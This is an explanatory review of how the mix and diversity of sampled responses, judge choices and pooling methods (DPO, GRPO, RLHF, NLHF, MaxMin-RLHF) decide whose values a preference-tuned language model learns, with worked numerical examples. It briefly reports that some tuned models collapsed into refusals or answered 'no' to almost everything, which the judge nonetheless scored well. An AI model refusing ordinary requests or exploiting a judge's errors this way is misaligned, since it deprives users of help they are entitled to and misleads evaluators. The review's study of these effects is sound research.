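For SFT and DPO, the cleanest comparison is between the two datasets that Llama-3.3-70B wrote, because they share the prompts, the generator, the judge, the training settings and the original model used for comparison. The 21-model dataset differs in more ways. When testing models tuned on it, Zhang and colleagues limited both the tuned and the original model to 256 tokens, compared with 4,096 in the other tests, and gave both the instructions used for the original PRISM responses. Shorter answers may leave less room to express a value, so the format could account for some of the 21-model dataset's disadvantage.

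The GRPO runs also use different KL penalties, from 0.05 to 0.4. With weak penalties, models trained on temperature samples tended to collapse into refusals when the target was survival or traditional values. Some models trained on the 21-model responses answered "no" to almost everything. Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty to prevent this, but a stronger penalty also limits real learning.

In four of the eight GRPO comparisons between the two Llama-written datasets, the penalties were the same. Negatively-correlated samples won all four:

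| Target value | Model | Penalty in both runs | Temperature | Negatively-correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 8B | 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.827 |
| Traditional | 70B | 0.05 | 0.616 | 0.794 |
| Self-expression | 70B | 0.4 | 0.433 | 0.637 |
| Secular-rational | 70B | 0.4 | 0.486 | 0.546 |

In the other four comparisons, the run with negatively correlated samples had a penalty only a quarter or an eighth as strong, so the responses may not account for its whole lead. The datasets therefore differ for GRPO too, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

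Because the same judge chooses the winners and scores the results, the experiment measures whether a model can learn GPT-4o's preferences, even if those preferences misrepresent traditional values. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge's accuracy was 85.8% on the traditional axis and 78.3% on the survival axis, counting a comparison as half correct when only the judge or only the human labeller called it a tie. The drawback is that the experiment also counts learning the judge's mistakes as success. The models that answered "no" to almost everything scored well with the judge, but few people with traditional values would want such a model.

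The judge may also reward answers for stating values explicitly. Some negatively correlated responses do this, such as one from Llama that begins "As someone who values productivity". After seeing examples chosen for secular-rational values, the 8B model began an answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective". A judge checking for values will notice such phrases, though a person may find them irritating. When Zhang and colleagues later collected Community Alignment, they told the model to leave out phrases like these.

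Even with equally varied responses, people's choices would be a weaker signal of the target value than the judge's, because the judge considers only that value. A religious user choosing between condolences also cares about warmth, length and tone, and may pick a secular answer because it is better written. The judge failed to teach a preference through temperature samples, which is strong evidence against those samples because a human group with the same preference would be harder to learn from. Its success with varied samples is weaker evidence that a model would learn well from people.

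Zhang and colleagues also consider their positive result weaker than their negative one, for a different reason. Learning two such broad axes does not guarantee that a model can learn narrower preferences. The experiment asks for responses with diverse values and then tests only values, so it does not test whether the same prompt would help a group that prefers, say, dry humour or a regional way of speaking.

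### Similar experiments by other researchers

The nearest independent test is by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. They tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two widely used preference datasets and measured how often the models supported or opposed positions on topics such as immigration. Preference tuning barely changed these stances. In both datasets, the winning and losing responses took similar positions and differed mostly in style.

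The researchers then selected 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets and had a Qwen model write one response in favour of a value and one against it. One version of the data always marked the supporting response as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing response. When the supporting response was preferred, DPO raised a 3B Llama model's probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53. SimPO, a related method without a reference policy, raised it by 0.15. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, did not change it. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did let the model change more. When the opposing response was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward the opposing position.

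This supports the claim that contrast between responses matters, and shows that contrast is not enough if the penalty keeps the model from changing much. However, the two stages of the study differ in more than the responses, since the researchers also replaced the original choices with their own labels.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the choices instead of the responses. They used multiple-choice survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. Both answers were always among the options, and the share of training examples that followed each group ranged from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models adopted the more common side's answers and exaggerated its majority. So tuning can readily pick up a group's opinions when the relevant answers are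 available. The exaggeration was weakest when training ended with GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has little to learn from when most of a model's sampled answers agree, which may also explain why it learned so little from Zhang and colleagues' temperature samples.

### Evidence from human choices

Two datasets of human choices, PRISM and Community Alignment, allow a rougher comparison. Annotators for both received the same instruction to start conversations about their values, but PRISM's responses came from 21 models through temperature sampling, while most of Community Alignment's came from one model through negatively correlated sampling.

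Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined how the paired responses in each dataset differ. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break the difference between two responses' embeddings into 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words. In PRISM, the features concern style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. In Community Alignment, they more often concern content and values, such as whether a response discusses the environment or offers practical steps instead of advice about attitude.

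The annotators' choices in Community Alignment revealed preferences on some of these features. After allowing for length, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, and those that recommended places off the beaten path were 7 points less likely. Environmental protection belongs to the self-expression end of the Inglehart-Welzel axis, towards which models lean in English. The choices may therefore show that many people do not share this lean, though some annotators may just have found sustainability irrelevant to their question. Movva and colleagues also predicted choices better when they gave each annotator their own weights on such features, which suggests that the dataset contains information about individual differences.

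This is the closest evidence that varied responses help reveal what people want, but it isn't from a controlled experiment. The two datasets differ in annotators, countries and prompts, and Smitha Milli is an author of both this study and the original one. A direct test would show the same people both temperature samples and negatively correlated samples for the same prompts, and none of these studies did that. Learning from people is also harder than learning from the judge. Across seven preference datasets, a reward model trained by Movva and colleagues averaged 0.766 at predicting choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

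Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, offer a possible reason why responses from 21 models helped so little. They trained reward models on random subsets of each dataset and looked for features that predicted which pairs the reward models would get right. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models had learned to recognise and favour the style of models that people tended to like. Using many generators makes this shortcut available, so a reward model may learn less about values. The analysis did not measure values directly, so it cannot show how much less.

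Community Alignment removes the shortcut because one model writes all the responses in a set. But Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse there on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators came from a second round of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues added to reach groups missing from the first. The cause is unclear, but the result shows that a reward model can still learn much less about some groups than about others from a dataset with varied responses.

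## How the mix of responses decides whose preference wins

The result depends on the generator even when the dataset has every kind of response and unlimited comparisons. If annotators disagree and the developer fits one reward to all their choices, the ranking can depend on how common each kind of response is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the general point that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral "human preference", because the score also reflects how the developer sampled the data.

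### What a pooled reward measures

The Borda score takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a related voting rule in the 18th century. It is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response to another one drawn at random from the generator:

Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ y′)], with y′ drawn from μ

P(y ≻ y′) is the share of all annotators who pick y over y′. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single reward fitted to the choices of annotators with differing preferences ranks responses by their Borda scores. The theorem assumes that pairs are drawn uniformly from a fixed list of responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that holds for any generator.

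That version assumes that the generator draws the two responses in a pair independently, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Fitting then minimises

−E[P(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′))]

At the minimum, a small change in the score of any one response makes no difference to this loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response y,

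E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E[P(y ≻ z)] = Borda(y), with z drawn from μ

The left side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual win rate. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

The generator's distribution μ appears on both sides of the equation. If everybody shares one reward r* and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, then P(y ≻ z) = σ(r*(y) − r*(z)), and r* solves the equation for any μ. When annotators differ, the average of their choice probabilities usually fits no single Bradley-Terry model. The fitted reward then cannot fit every comparison exactly, and it fits the most frequent ones best.

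The mix of responses can change which of two responses ranks higher only if the data contains at least three different responses. With only two, the one that most annotators prefer scores higher whatever the mix.

Real reward models also cannot score each response independently, because one network scores them all. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the fitted reward can reverse a ranking on which every annotator agrees. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case, and actual training adds further errors.

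### How a third response changes the winner

Let A be a secular condolence, B one that briefly mentions faith, and C a long prayer. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Every annotator always picks the response they rank higher.

| Opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |

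A response that meets a copy of itself wins half the time. If c is the share of C in the pool of responses, A's lead over B in Borda score is

0.1 · (1 − c) − 0.4 · c = 0.1 − 0.5c

A wins when c is below 0.2 and B wins when it is above, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in both cases. The next table gives solutions to the fitting equation for several mixes in which A and B are equally common. The last column shows how often a tuned model gives A, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often.

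| Share of C | Borda score, A | Borda score, B | Reward of A minus reward of B | Tuned model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.21 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 50% |
| 1/3 | 0.567 | 0.633 | −0.31 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.725 | −0.76 | 0.05% |

A result from Siththaranjan and colleagues helps explain the reversal. They show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across annotators, where each annotator ranks the whole pool. The pool therefore affects how strong each preference appears. The 60% rank no other response between A and B, while the 40% rank the prayers between B and A. Adding more prayers makes B and A seem further apart for the 40%, which gives that group's preference more weight.

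Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested exactly these proportions in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They simulated people with favourite colours, with blue as A, red as B and green as C, and generated 2,048 comparisons per dataset. They then tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name its favourite colour. The model tuned with RLHF almost always answered blue when the data contained only blue and red, but almost always answered red when green made up a third of the options. The answers were single words and the choices had no noise, so the experiment confirms the theorem in a real training run but does not measure how often such reversals happen with ordinary text.

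### The same effect with rare religious answers

In the earlier examples, a preference for a religious answer was hard to estimate because such answers were rare in the data. Pooling also adds a bias that more data does not remove.

Suppose a fraction p of the pool is religious. Take one very well-written religious condolence and one equally well-written secular one, and let all the others be ordinary. Religious users have a reward 2 higher for religious answers, secular users have the opposite preference, and everyone has a reward 2 higher for the well-written ones. When p is small, most opponents are ordinary secular condolences:

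- A religious user picks the well-written religious condolence over such an opponent 98% of the time, and the well-written secular one 88% of the time. This user adds 10 percentage points to the religious condolence's lead.
- A secular user picks the well-written secular condolence 88% of the time and the religious one 50% of the time. This user adds 38 points to the secular condolence's lead.

So each secular user has nearly four times as much influence on the ranking as each religious user. Among religious users, a well-written secular condolence already beats ordinary ones easily, so a religious one can win only slightly more often.

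For the religious condolence to come first, the share of annotators who are religious must exceed about 0.79 − 0.58p:

| Share of religious responses in the pool | Share of religious annotators needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% |

At p = 0.04, the secular condolence still ranks first when 70% of annotators are religious, even though 65% of all annotators would pick the religious one in a direct comparison. The bias depends on the quality of the responses as well as the mix. If both condolences were no better than the other responses, the threshold would be 50% at any p. But tuning raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses, so the ranking of the best ones matters most.

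Balancing the pool gives majority rule in this example because the two groups have exactly opposite preferences. In general, no mix of responses is neutral. For instance, when the pool contains equal shares of A, B and C, the response that 60% of annotators rank first loses.

### Near-duplicates

The share of each kind of response also depends on how many versions of it the generator writes. Suppose a pool has ten condolences, one of which is the prayer C. The prayer's share is 0.1, so A wins. If the generator also writes two paraphrases of the prayer, the share rises to 3 in 12, or 0.25, and B wins, even though the developer has learned nothing new about what people want.

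Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call such near-duplicates approximate clones in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They define a fitting method as robust if, for any small tolerance, adding a response close enough to an existing one changes no reward by more than that tolerance and gives the two near-duplicates nearly equal rewards. They prove that the standard fit, with its usual penalty on large rewards, is not robust.

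Their remedy gives each response y a weight w(y). They place all responses in a space where similar texts lie close together, and w(y) is the fraction of that space closer to y than to any other response in the data. The method then minimises

−Σ w(y₁) · w(y₂) · P(y₁ ≻ y₂) · log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Near-duplicates share a region, so they divide its weight between them. In an example with a unit square, responses at three corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response next to one of the heavier corners leaves that pair with a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two with 0.34 and 0.24. The weights of distant responses change a little, and less so the closer the duplicate is.

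Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones, provided that no annotator's reward changes too sharply between nearby responses. They also assume that the share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair is known. In practice, language models often write new responses for each comparison, so each response may appear only once. Procaccia and colleagues therefore suggest grouping similar responses.

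The researchers also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but adding near-duplicates put art first. With the weighted fit, the average rewards barely changed. The researchers chose this case to show the problem and say it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

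The method also requires a measure of similarity, and Halpern and colleagues note that its guarantee depends on which measure is chosen. An embedding may place a religious and a secular condolence close together because their wording is similar, even though a religious user assigns them very different rewards. The assumption that nearby responses have similar rewards then fails, and the method may give both texts little weight because it treats them as near-duplicates.

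Even with a good measure of similarity, the weights decide whose preference wins. In the example with A, B and C, the weighted fit replaces c with the weight of the region around the prayers. If that region takes up more than a fifth of the space, B wins. The researcher who defines the space now sets the mix, as the generator did before. Weighting also cannot add a kind of response that the data lacks. If the data has no prayers, the region where they would lie is assigned to the nearest existing response, so a condolence that nobody would call a prayer may gain weight.

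Duplicates cause a further problem when annotators choose from three or more responses at once. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but standard reward models predict that it will, because they assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (the "IIA" of the title).

### How much average utility the mix can cost

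Whether A or B should win depends on how much each group values each response. Suppose the 60% have utilities of 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, and the 40% have utilities of 1 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for A. The average utility is 0.6 for A and 0.76 for B, so a pool with many prayers gives the better result. If the majority's utility for B were 0.1, B's average would fall to 0.46, and A would be better. Annotators who always pick the response they rank higher would make the same choices in both cases, so the data cannot show which mix is right.

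Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the tuned policy's average utility. A distortion of 2 means that a method may achieve only half the possible average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability b. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, b is about 4.6.

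The worst-case factor in Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee comes from this analysis. It equals 2.34 at b = 4.6, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a lower factor. How far RLHF exceeds this limit depends on how the developer samples pairs. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

When the generator draws both responses independently and nothing keeps the tuned policy near the reference policy, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the factor, or about 5.5 at b = 4.6. This holds for any mix that includes every response. For large b, the distortion can be about b or more.

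The bound breaks down when the policy has to stay near a reference policy that differs greatly from the generator. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, X, Y and Z. The following numbers fit their construction with b = 10:

- Three people in 10,000 have a utility of 1 for Y and 0 for the others. Everyone else has utilities of 0.1 for X, 0 for Y and 1 for Z.
- Z makes up 99.98% of the pool, so the scores of X and Y depend almost entirely on how they do against Z.
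- Both nearly always lose to it, but Y wins 0.035% of the time, thanks to its few admirers, and X wins 0.027%. The fitted reward therefore ranks Y above X.
- The reference policy almost never gives Z and gives X and Y about half the time each. The limit on KL divergence keeps Z rare, so tuning mostly chooses between X and Y, and it chooses Y.

X has an average utility of 0.1 and Y has 0.0003, so the tuned model does more than 300 times worse than it could. The loss grows exponentially with b. The example is extreme because the generator almost always writes Z and the reference policy almost never does, but developers do reuse comparisons from one model to tune another. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the generator and the reference policy are the same.

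Pairs can also be drawn so that one response affects what the other is likely to be. For some ways of drawing such pairs, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit, whatever the value of b. Negatively-correlated sampling draws responses dependently, so the bound for independent pairs does not cover it. The theorem on dependent pairs shows only that some harmful scheme exists, so it is not evidence that negatively-correlated sampling does worse in practice. But responses that reveal preferences well may still distort a single reward fitted to everyone's choices.

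Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is an alternative that fits no reward. It looks for a policy whose responses would win, on average, at least half of annotators' comparisons against those of any other allowed policy. Its distortion equals the lower limit for every mix of responses, because it uses the win rate within each pair and not how often the pair occurs. In the colour experiment, a method from this family still produced blue answers after Maura-Rivero and colleagues added green.

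NLHF still depends on coverage, since Gölz and colleagues require every pair of responses to have some chance of appearing. Their error bound for finite data depends on n · m², where n is the number of people, each giving one comparison, and m is the probability of the rarest response. With 10,000 people and a rarest response of 1%, that product is only 1. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact duplicates do not affect NLHF, but near-duplicates can, however similar they are.

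Removing the generator's influence still doesn't make the result fair to both groups. In the example with A, B and C, NLHF always gives A, which 40% of annotators rank last. A also wins at every mix of responses if developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward, which Halpern and colleagues say many do. This vote treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that some loss remains with any method that uses only comparisons, even if the comparisons are unlimited and there is no noise or disagreement between people. In the paper's setup, tuning chooses among strategies that a pretrained model already has, but the model cannot tell some prompts apart. Different prompts then have the same effect as disagreeing voters, and the possible loss grows at least as fast as the square root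 of the number of strategies.

### Survey options and voting agendas

Survey researchers have long known that the answer options they offer affect the opinions they measure. In 1980, Graham Kalton and colleagues reported experiments in which more people gave a neutral answer when the question offered one. Without that option, a survey would count more people on each side of an issue. Similarly, annotators choosing between two secular condolences have no way to reject both.

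The comparison with surveys is closest for missing responses. Adding an option to a survey changes what people answer, but in the example with A, B and C, each person's choice between A and B stays the same and only the weight of those choices changes. A survey that reported the share of people who prefer A to B would not have this problem, which arises because a reward model combines many different comparisons into one score.

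Voting theory has a closer parallel in agenda-setting, where the person who decides what people vote on, and in what order, can influence the outcome. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three voters who prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red, each by two votes to one. Suppose they vote on two colours, then on the winner against the third. If they start with red and blue, red wins the first vote and then loses to green. The colour left out of the first vote always wins, so the person who sets the order can make any colour win.

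The mix of responses a generator produces can also decide which preference wins under a pooled reward. If the three colours are equally common, they have equal Borda scores. If blue makes up 40% of the pool and the others 30% each, red has the highest score, 0.517, because it is compared more often with blue, the colour it beats. One colour can also win without anyone intending it. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment on the cycle, the colours were equally common, but RLHF still settled on green with near certainty, which they attribute to chance differences in training. The method from the NLHF family produced each colour about a third of the time.

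Choosing the mix of responses can give more control over the outcome than choosing the order of votes. When 60% rank A first, A wins every majority vote in any order, but a pooled reward ranks B first once prayers make up more than a fifth of the pool. A developer could exploit this by adding paraphrases of a chosen response. Annotators can exploit pooling too. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people may gain influence under the Borda rule by misreporting their preferences.

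### Separate rewards for each group

A developer can keep the mix from favoring one group over the other by fitting a separate reward for each. A has the highest Borda score at every mix in the 60% group's data, and B does in the 40% group's data. If all members of a group share one reward and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the mix changes neither the ranking of the responses nor the gaps between their rewards, as long as the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through other responses. The mix then affects only how many comparisons the developer needs.

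The mix of responses still tilts the result within a group whose members disagree. A group labelled "religious" may include people of several faiths, and the mix of religious responses then influences which faith's preferences the group's reward reflects. Using smaller groups reduces this disagreement but leaves less data for each group. Brodkey and colleagues show that K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K combinations of membership, or 1,024 for ten groups, though their method avoids fitting a policy for each combination. They also prove that a group loses little average utility when almost all its members share a favourite response that the policy is free to give.

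Fitting a separate reward for each group requires knowing which choices came from the same group. Halpern and colleagues explain that without group labels, one comparison per person isn't enough, because a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same data as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. They report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people, under certain conditions on the form of their preferences.

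The developer must also be able to tell which group a user belongs to, and can then give each group its own policy. Brodkey and colleagues give the simplest case: two equally large groups, each with a utility of 1 for its own favourite and 0 for the other's. A single policy can achieve an average utility of only 0.5, while two policies, one for each group, achieve 1.

Separate rewards still cannot recover a preference about responses that the generator never wrote.

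### What worst-group methods can repair

When one policy has to serve every group, MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues) learns a reward for each group and then looks for the policy that maximizes the lowest group reward. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one. Because the method fits the rewards separately, the mix of responses also no longer shifts the result toward one group.

In the earlier example, the 60% have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for A, B and C, and the 40% have 0, 1 and 0.5. Here we assume that the developer knows these numbers exactly and that there is no KL penalty. If the policy gives A with probability q and B otherwise, the majority's expected utility is 0.6 + 0.4q and the minority's is 1 − q. The lower of the two is highest at q = 0.29, where both groups get 0.71. Neither the groups' sizes nor the share of prayers in the pool affects this result.

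Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. If the developer's estimates for the majority are all 0.3 too low, the majority seems worse off than it is, so a worst-group method raises q to 0.5, and the minority's utility falls from 0.71 to 0.5. The method therefore needs a rule for putting the groups' rewards on one scale, such as setting each group's reward for the reference policy to zero. The data doesn't determine this rule, and if the rule uses the average response in the pool, the result again depends on the generator's mix of responses.

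Missing responses do more damage. If the generator never writes B, the policy can give only A or C. The majority then gets q and the minority gets 0.5 · (1 − q), so the best available result is q = 1/3, which gives both groups 0.33 instead of 0.71. The majority loses too, even though B was the minority's favourite, because both groups liked B reasonably well.

The method may fail to identify the badly served group. If two groups disagree only about religion and every response is secular, the method fits the same rewards to both, so every policy appears to serve them equally well. The worst-group objective then gives religious users no extra weight, even though the response they would like most is missing.

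## Whether generalisation or newly sampled responses can fill the gap

A missing kind of response matters only if nothing else makes up for it. A reward model might extrapolate from the responses it was trained on, the language model might already contain information about what a group values, or the developer might collect new comparisons as the model changes. These can all help a group, but all three tend to fail when nobody in the group has compared responses that differ on the value in question.

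### Extrapolating to unseen responses

DPO sometimes makes both the winning and the losing responses in its training data less likely. This looks like a fault, but Song and colleagues argue that it is the right behaviour when the best response is not in the data and the model can extrapolate to it. Their Example 6.1 has one prompt and three responses, with two features each:

φ(y₁) = (1, 0), φ(y₂) = (½, ½), φ(y₃) = (0, 1)

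In the example of the bereaved user, the first feature measures secular content and the second measures religious content. Response y₁ is a secular condolence, y₂ mentions faith briefly and y₃ is wholly religious. The reference policy produces each response a third of the time, but the dataset compares only y₁ and y₂.

The published example gives the features weights of 10 and 1. This makes y₁ the best response, although the argument needs it to be y₃. Swapping the weights corrects the example, and the rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10. The extrapolation works as follows:

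1. Annotators pick y₂ over y₁ 98.9% of the time, because its reward is 4.5 higher.
2. Moving from y₁ to y₂ changes the features by (−½, ½). With enough comparisons, the developer learns that this change is worth 4.5.
3. Moving from y₂ to y₃ changes the features by the same amount. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, this step must also be worth 4.5, so y₃ ranks first.
4. With β = 1, the tuned policy gives y₃ 98.9% of the time, y₂ 1.1% and y₁ 0.01%.

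Response y₂ wins almost every comparison, but its probability still falls from 33% to 1.1% because the trained model favours y₃ even more. The generator never produces y₃, so the probability ratio between a policy that always gives y₃ and the generator is infinite, but a feature-based measure of coverage is finite. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common in the data, that measure is 10 for a policy that always gives y₃ and 2 for one that always gives either of the others.

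Song and colleagues also tested this in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. Only 50 of the responses appeared in the 10,000 comparisons, and the best response was not among them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model made the best response more likely and the responses preferred in the data less likely. In a second simulation, with 500 responses, the learner treated each response as unrelated to the others. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses but could not distinguish good ones from bad ones.

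The first simulation worked because the 50 compared responses varied in all 16 features. The best response consisted entirely of the first feature, which had a weight of 5. If that feature had been the same in all 50 responses, the comparisons could not have revealed its weight.

When all the condolences a group compares are secular but differ in warmth, the reward model may correctly predict that the group would like a warmer condolence than any in the data. But its score for a religious condolence depends on which features the network happens to use for both religious text and other text. If religious condolences share features with formal ones, for example, a group that dislikes formal condolences will appear to dislike religious ones too.

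Extrapolation can also get the direction of a preference right but go too far. In the earlier example of a secular condolence (A), one that mentions faith briefly (B) and a long prayer (C), 40% of annotators prefer B to A. A reward that keeps rising with religious content would rank C first for them, but they prefer B to C. Comparing B with C would reveal the mistake only if the generator writes some prayers.

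### What the model already knows

Zhang and colleagues think the problem is how models behave by default, not a lack of knowledge of other values. Their prompt for diverse values raised the share of candidate sets with a survival response from 30% to 53%. A model that can write such responses may not need to learn how from a dataset.

Prompting may be enough for a user who knows what they want and says so. Someone who asks for religious comfort can get it from a model whose training data never compared religious and secular condolences. A developer can also add a principle to the model's instructions, such as "if the user mentions their faith, affirm it". This changes the default for everyone it covers without any comparison data.

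But the principle doesn't determine which religious condolence people would like best, or how much warmth or brevity they would give up for it, so the developer has to guess or ask them.

A developer who uses a written principle to label training data also needs varied responses to label. In the earlier tuning experiments, GPT-4o was in effect applying such a principle, but models trained on its choices between ordinary samples from one model learned very little about traditional values. The principle has to influence what the model writes as well as which response is chosen. In the first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model revises its own responses to fit written principles and is then trained on the revisions.

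A more ambitious proposal is to have the model play members of the group and choose on their behalf. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson that models standing in for human participants can misrepresent identity groups and understate the differences within them. For example, a model may portray religious users as more uniformly religious than they are.

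Even accurate knowledge of a group's attitudes may not predict which responses it prefers. Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey partly because it is unclear how general attitudes translate into preferences between chatbot answers. A model that inferred people's choices from their national values would have predicted large differences between countries. The survey did not find such differences, though near-random choices could have hidden them.

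Simulated choices can also look more reliable than they are. Suppose the model simulates religious users as picking a religious condolence 88% of the time, but real users pick it 60% of the time. Ten thousand simulated choices will give a very precise estimate of 88%. Twenty real choices would usually reveal the error, because users would pick the religious condolence about 12 times instead of 17 or 18.

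A generator that gives religious answers 4% of the time has to produce about 260 independently drawn pairs to yield those twenty informative ones. If the model is asked to write one religious and one secular condolence for each pair, twenty pairs are enough. The model's knowledge is therefore most useful for writing the responses, as in negatively-correlated sampling, while people from the group choose between them.

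### How a rare response fares in a feedback loop

In online collection, annotators' choices shape the model that writes the next batch. Whether responses that the starting model rarely writes become more common in later batches depends on who the annotators are and how the developer uses their choices.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse such loops for IPO, the method with a squared loss. With unlimited comparisons, its exact solution is

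π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(Borda(y)/β)

where the Borda score is, as before, the share of comparisons that y wins against responses from the generator. This makes it possible to follow a rare response from one batch to the next.

Suppose the model gives religious condolences 4% of the time. As in the first example of pooling, 30% of annotators pick a religious condolence over a secular one 88% of the time, and the rest do so 12% of the time. Overall, religious condolences win about 35% of these comparisons. With only two kinds of response, this gives secular ones a Borda score 0.152 higher, whatever the mix. With β = 0.1, each round of tuning divides the odds of a religious answer by about 4.6. If the tuned model then becomes both the generator and the reference policy for the next round, religious answers soon disappear:

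| Batch | Religious share of responses | Informative pairs in 10,000 | Judged by religious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 768 | 230 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 179 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 40 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.04% | 9 | 3 |

A developer who decides after the fourth batch to fit a separate reward for religious users will find only three informative pairs in the newest data. The group's coverage ratio also worsens. With the original model as the reference, the best policy for religious users would give them a religious answer 65% of the time, which is 16 times the rate in the first batch and 72 times the rate in the second.

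Other arrangements lead to different results:

- If the developer keeps the original model as the reference policy, the religious share falls to 0.9% after one round and stays there.
- If annotators judge only ten pairs for some type of prompt, there is a 45% chance that none of them contrasts a religious answer with a secular one. Nothing then rewards or penalises religious answers directly, so they stay at about 4%.
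- If religious users' choices tune a separate model for them, religious answers rise to 65% after one round. About 45% of the pairs in the next batch are then informative, compared with 8% in the first.

In the last case, online collection succeeds without a special method for finding rare responses. This works only if the group's own choices control the model and the first batch contains enough religious answers for those choices to have an effect.

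A loop can also change which group's preference wins, even if no annotator's preferences change. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators prefer A to B and B to C, and 40% prefer B to C and C to A. If the three responses start out equally common, one round with β = 0.1 makes B the most common at 65%, followed by A at 33% and C at 2%. Now that C is rare, A has the higher Borda score, and after another round it leads with 55%. If the developer keeps updating the reference policy, almost all responses are eventually A, even though 40% of annotators rank it last.

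### Evidence for and against narrowing

Chen and colleagues prove that sampling more of the preferred responses can make the tuned policy less varied, even in a single round. Their theorem covers cases where everyone shares one Bradley-Terry reward, and some others. Suppose annotators pick one good condolence over another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Both nearly always beat many poor ones, which score 4 below the weaker of the two.

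If 90% of the pool is poor, the two good condolences are mostly compared with poor responses, which both of them beat, so their Borda scores differ by only 0.03. If the model has improved and only 10% of the pool is poor, they are mostly compared with each other, and the difference is 0.21. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the two equally often, the higher-scoring one's share of their combined probability is 58% in the first case and 89% in the second, although the annotators' tastes are the same in both. Better sampling has made the ranking clearer, but it has also cut the other response's share from 42% to 11%, even though more than a quarter of the annotators preferred that response.

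Chen and colleagues find that, over repeated rounds, aggressive updates and highly on-policy sampling can drive the model towards a few extreme answers. If preferences form a cycle, like the colours in the previous section, the model can swing back and forth. They prove that other settings lead to a stable result, and find similar behaviour for DPO. In their analysis, sampling from the model is not always harmful. When one response beats every other in a majority vote, some way of sampling always makes it the most likely response, and this involves generating preferred responses more often.

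Narrowing can happen in a single round of tuning. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that ordinary RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. For example, with β = 0.1 and a neutral reference policy, a four-to-one preference among annotators becomes odds of about a million to one in the tuned model. A later batch of responses from that model would contain almost none that the minority prefers.

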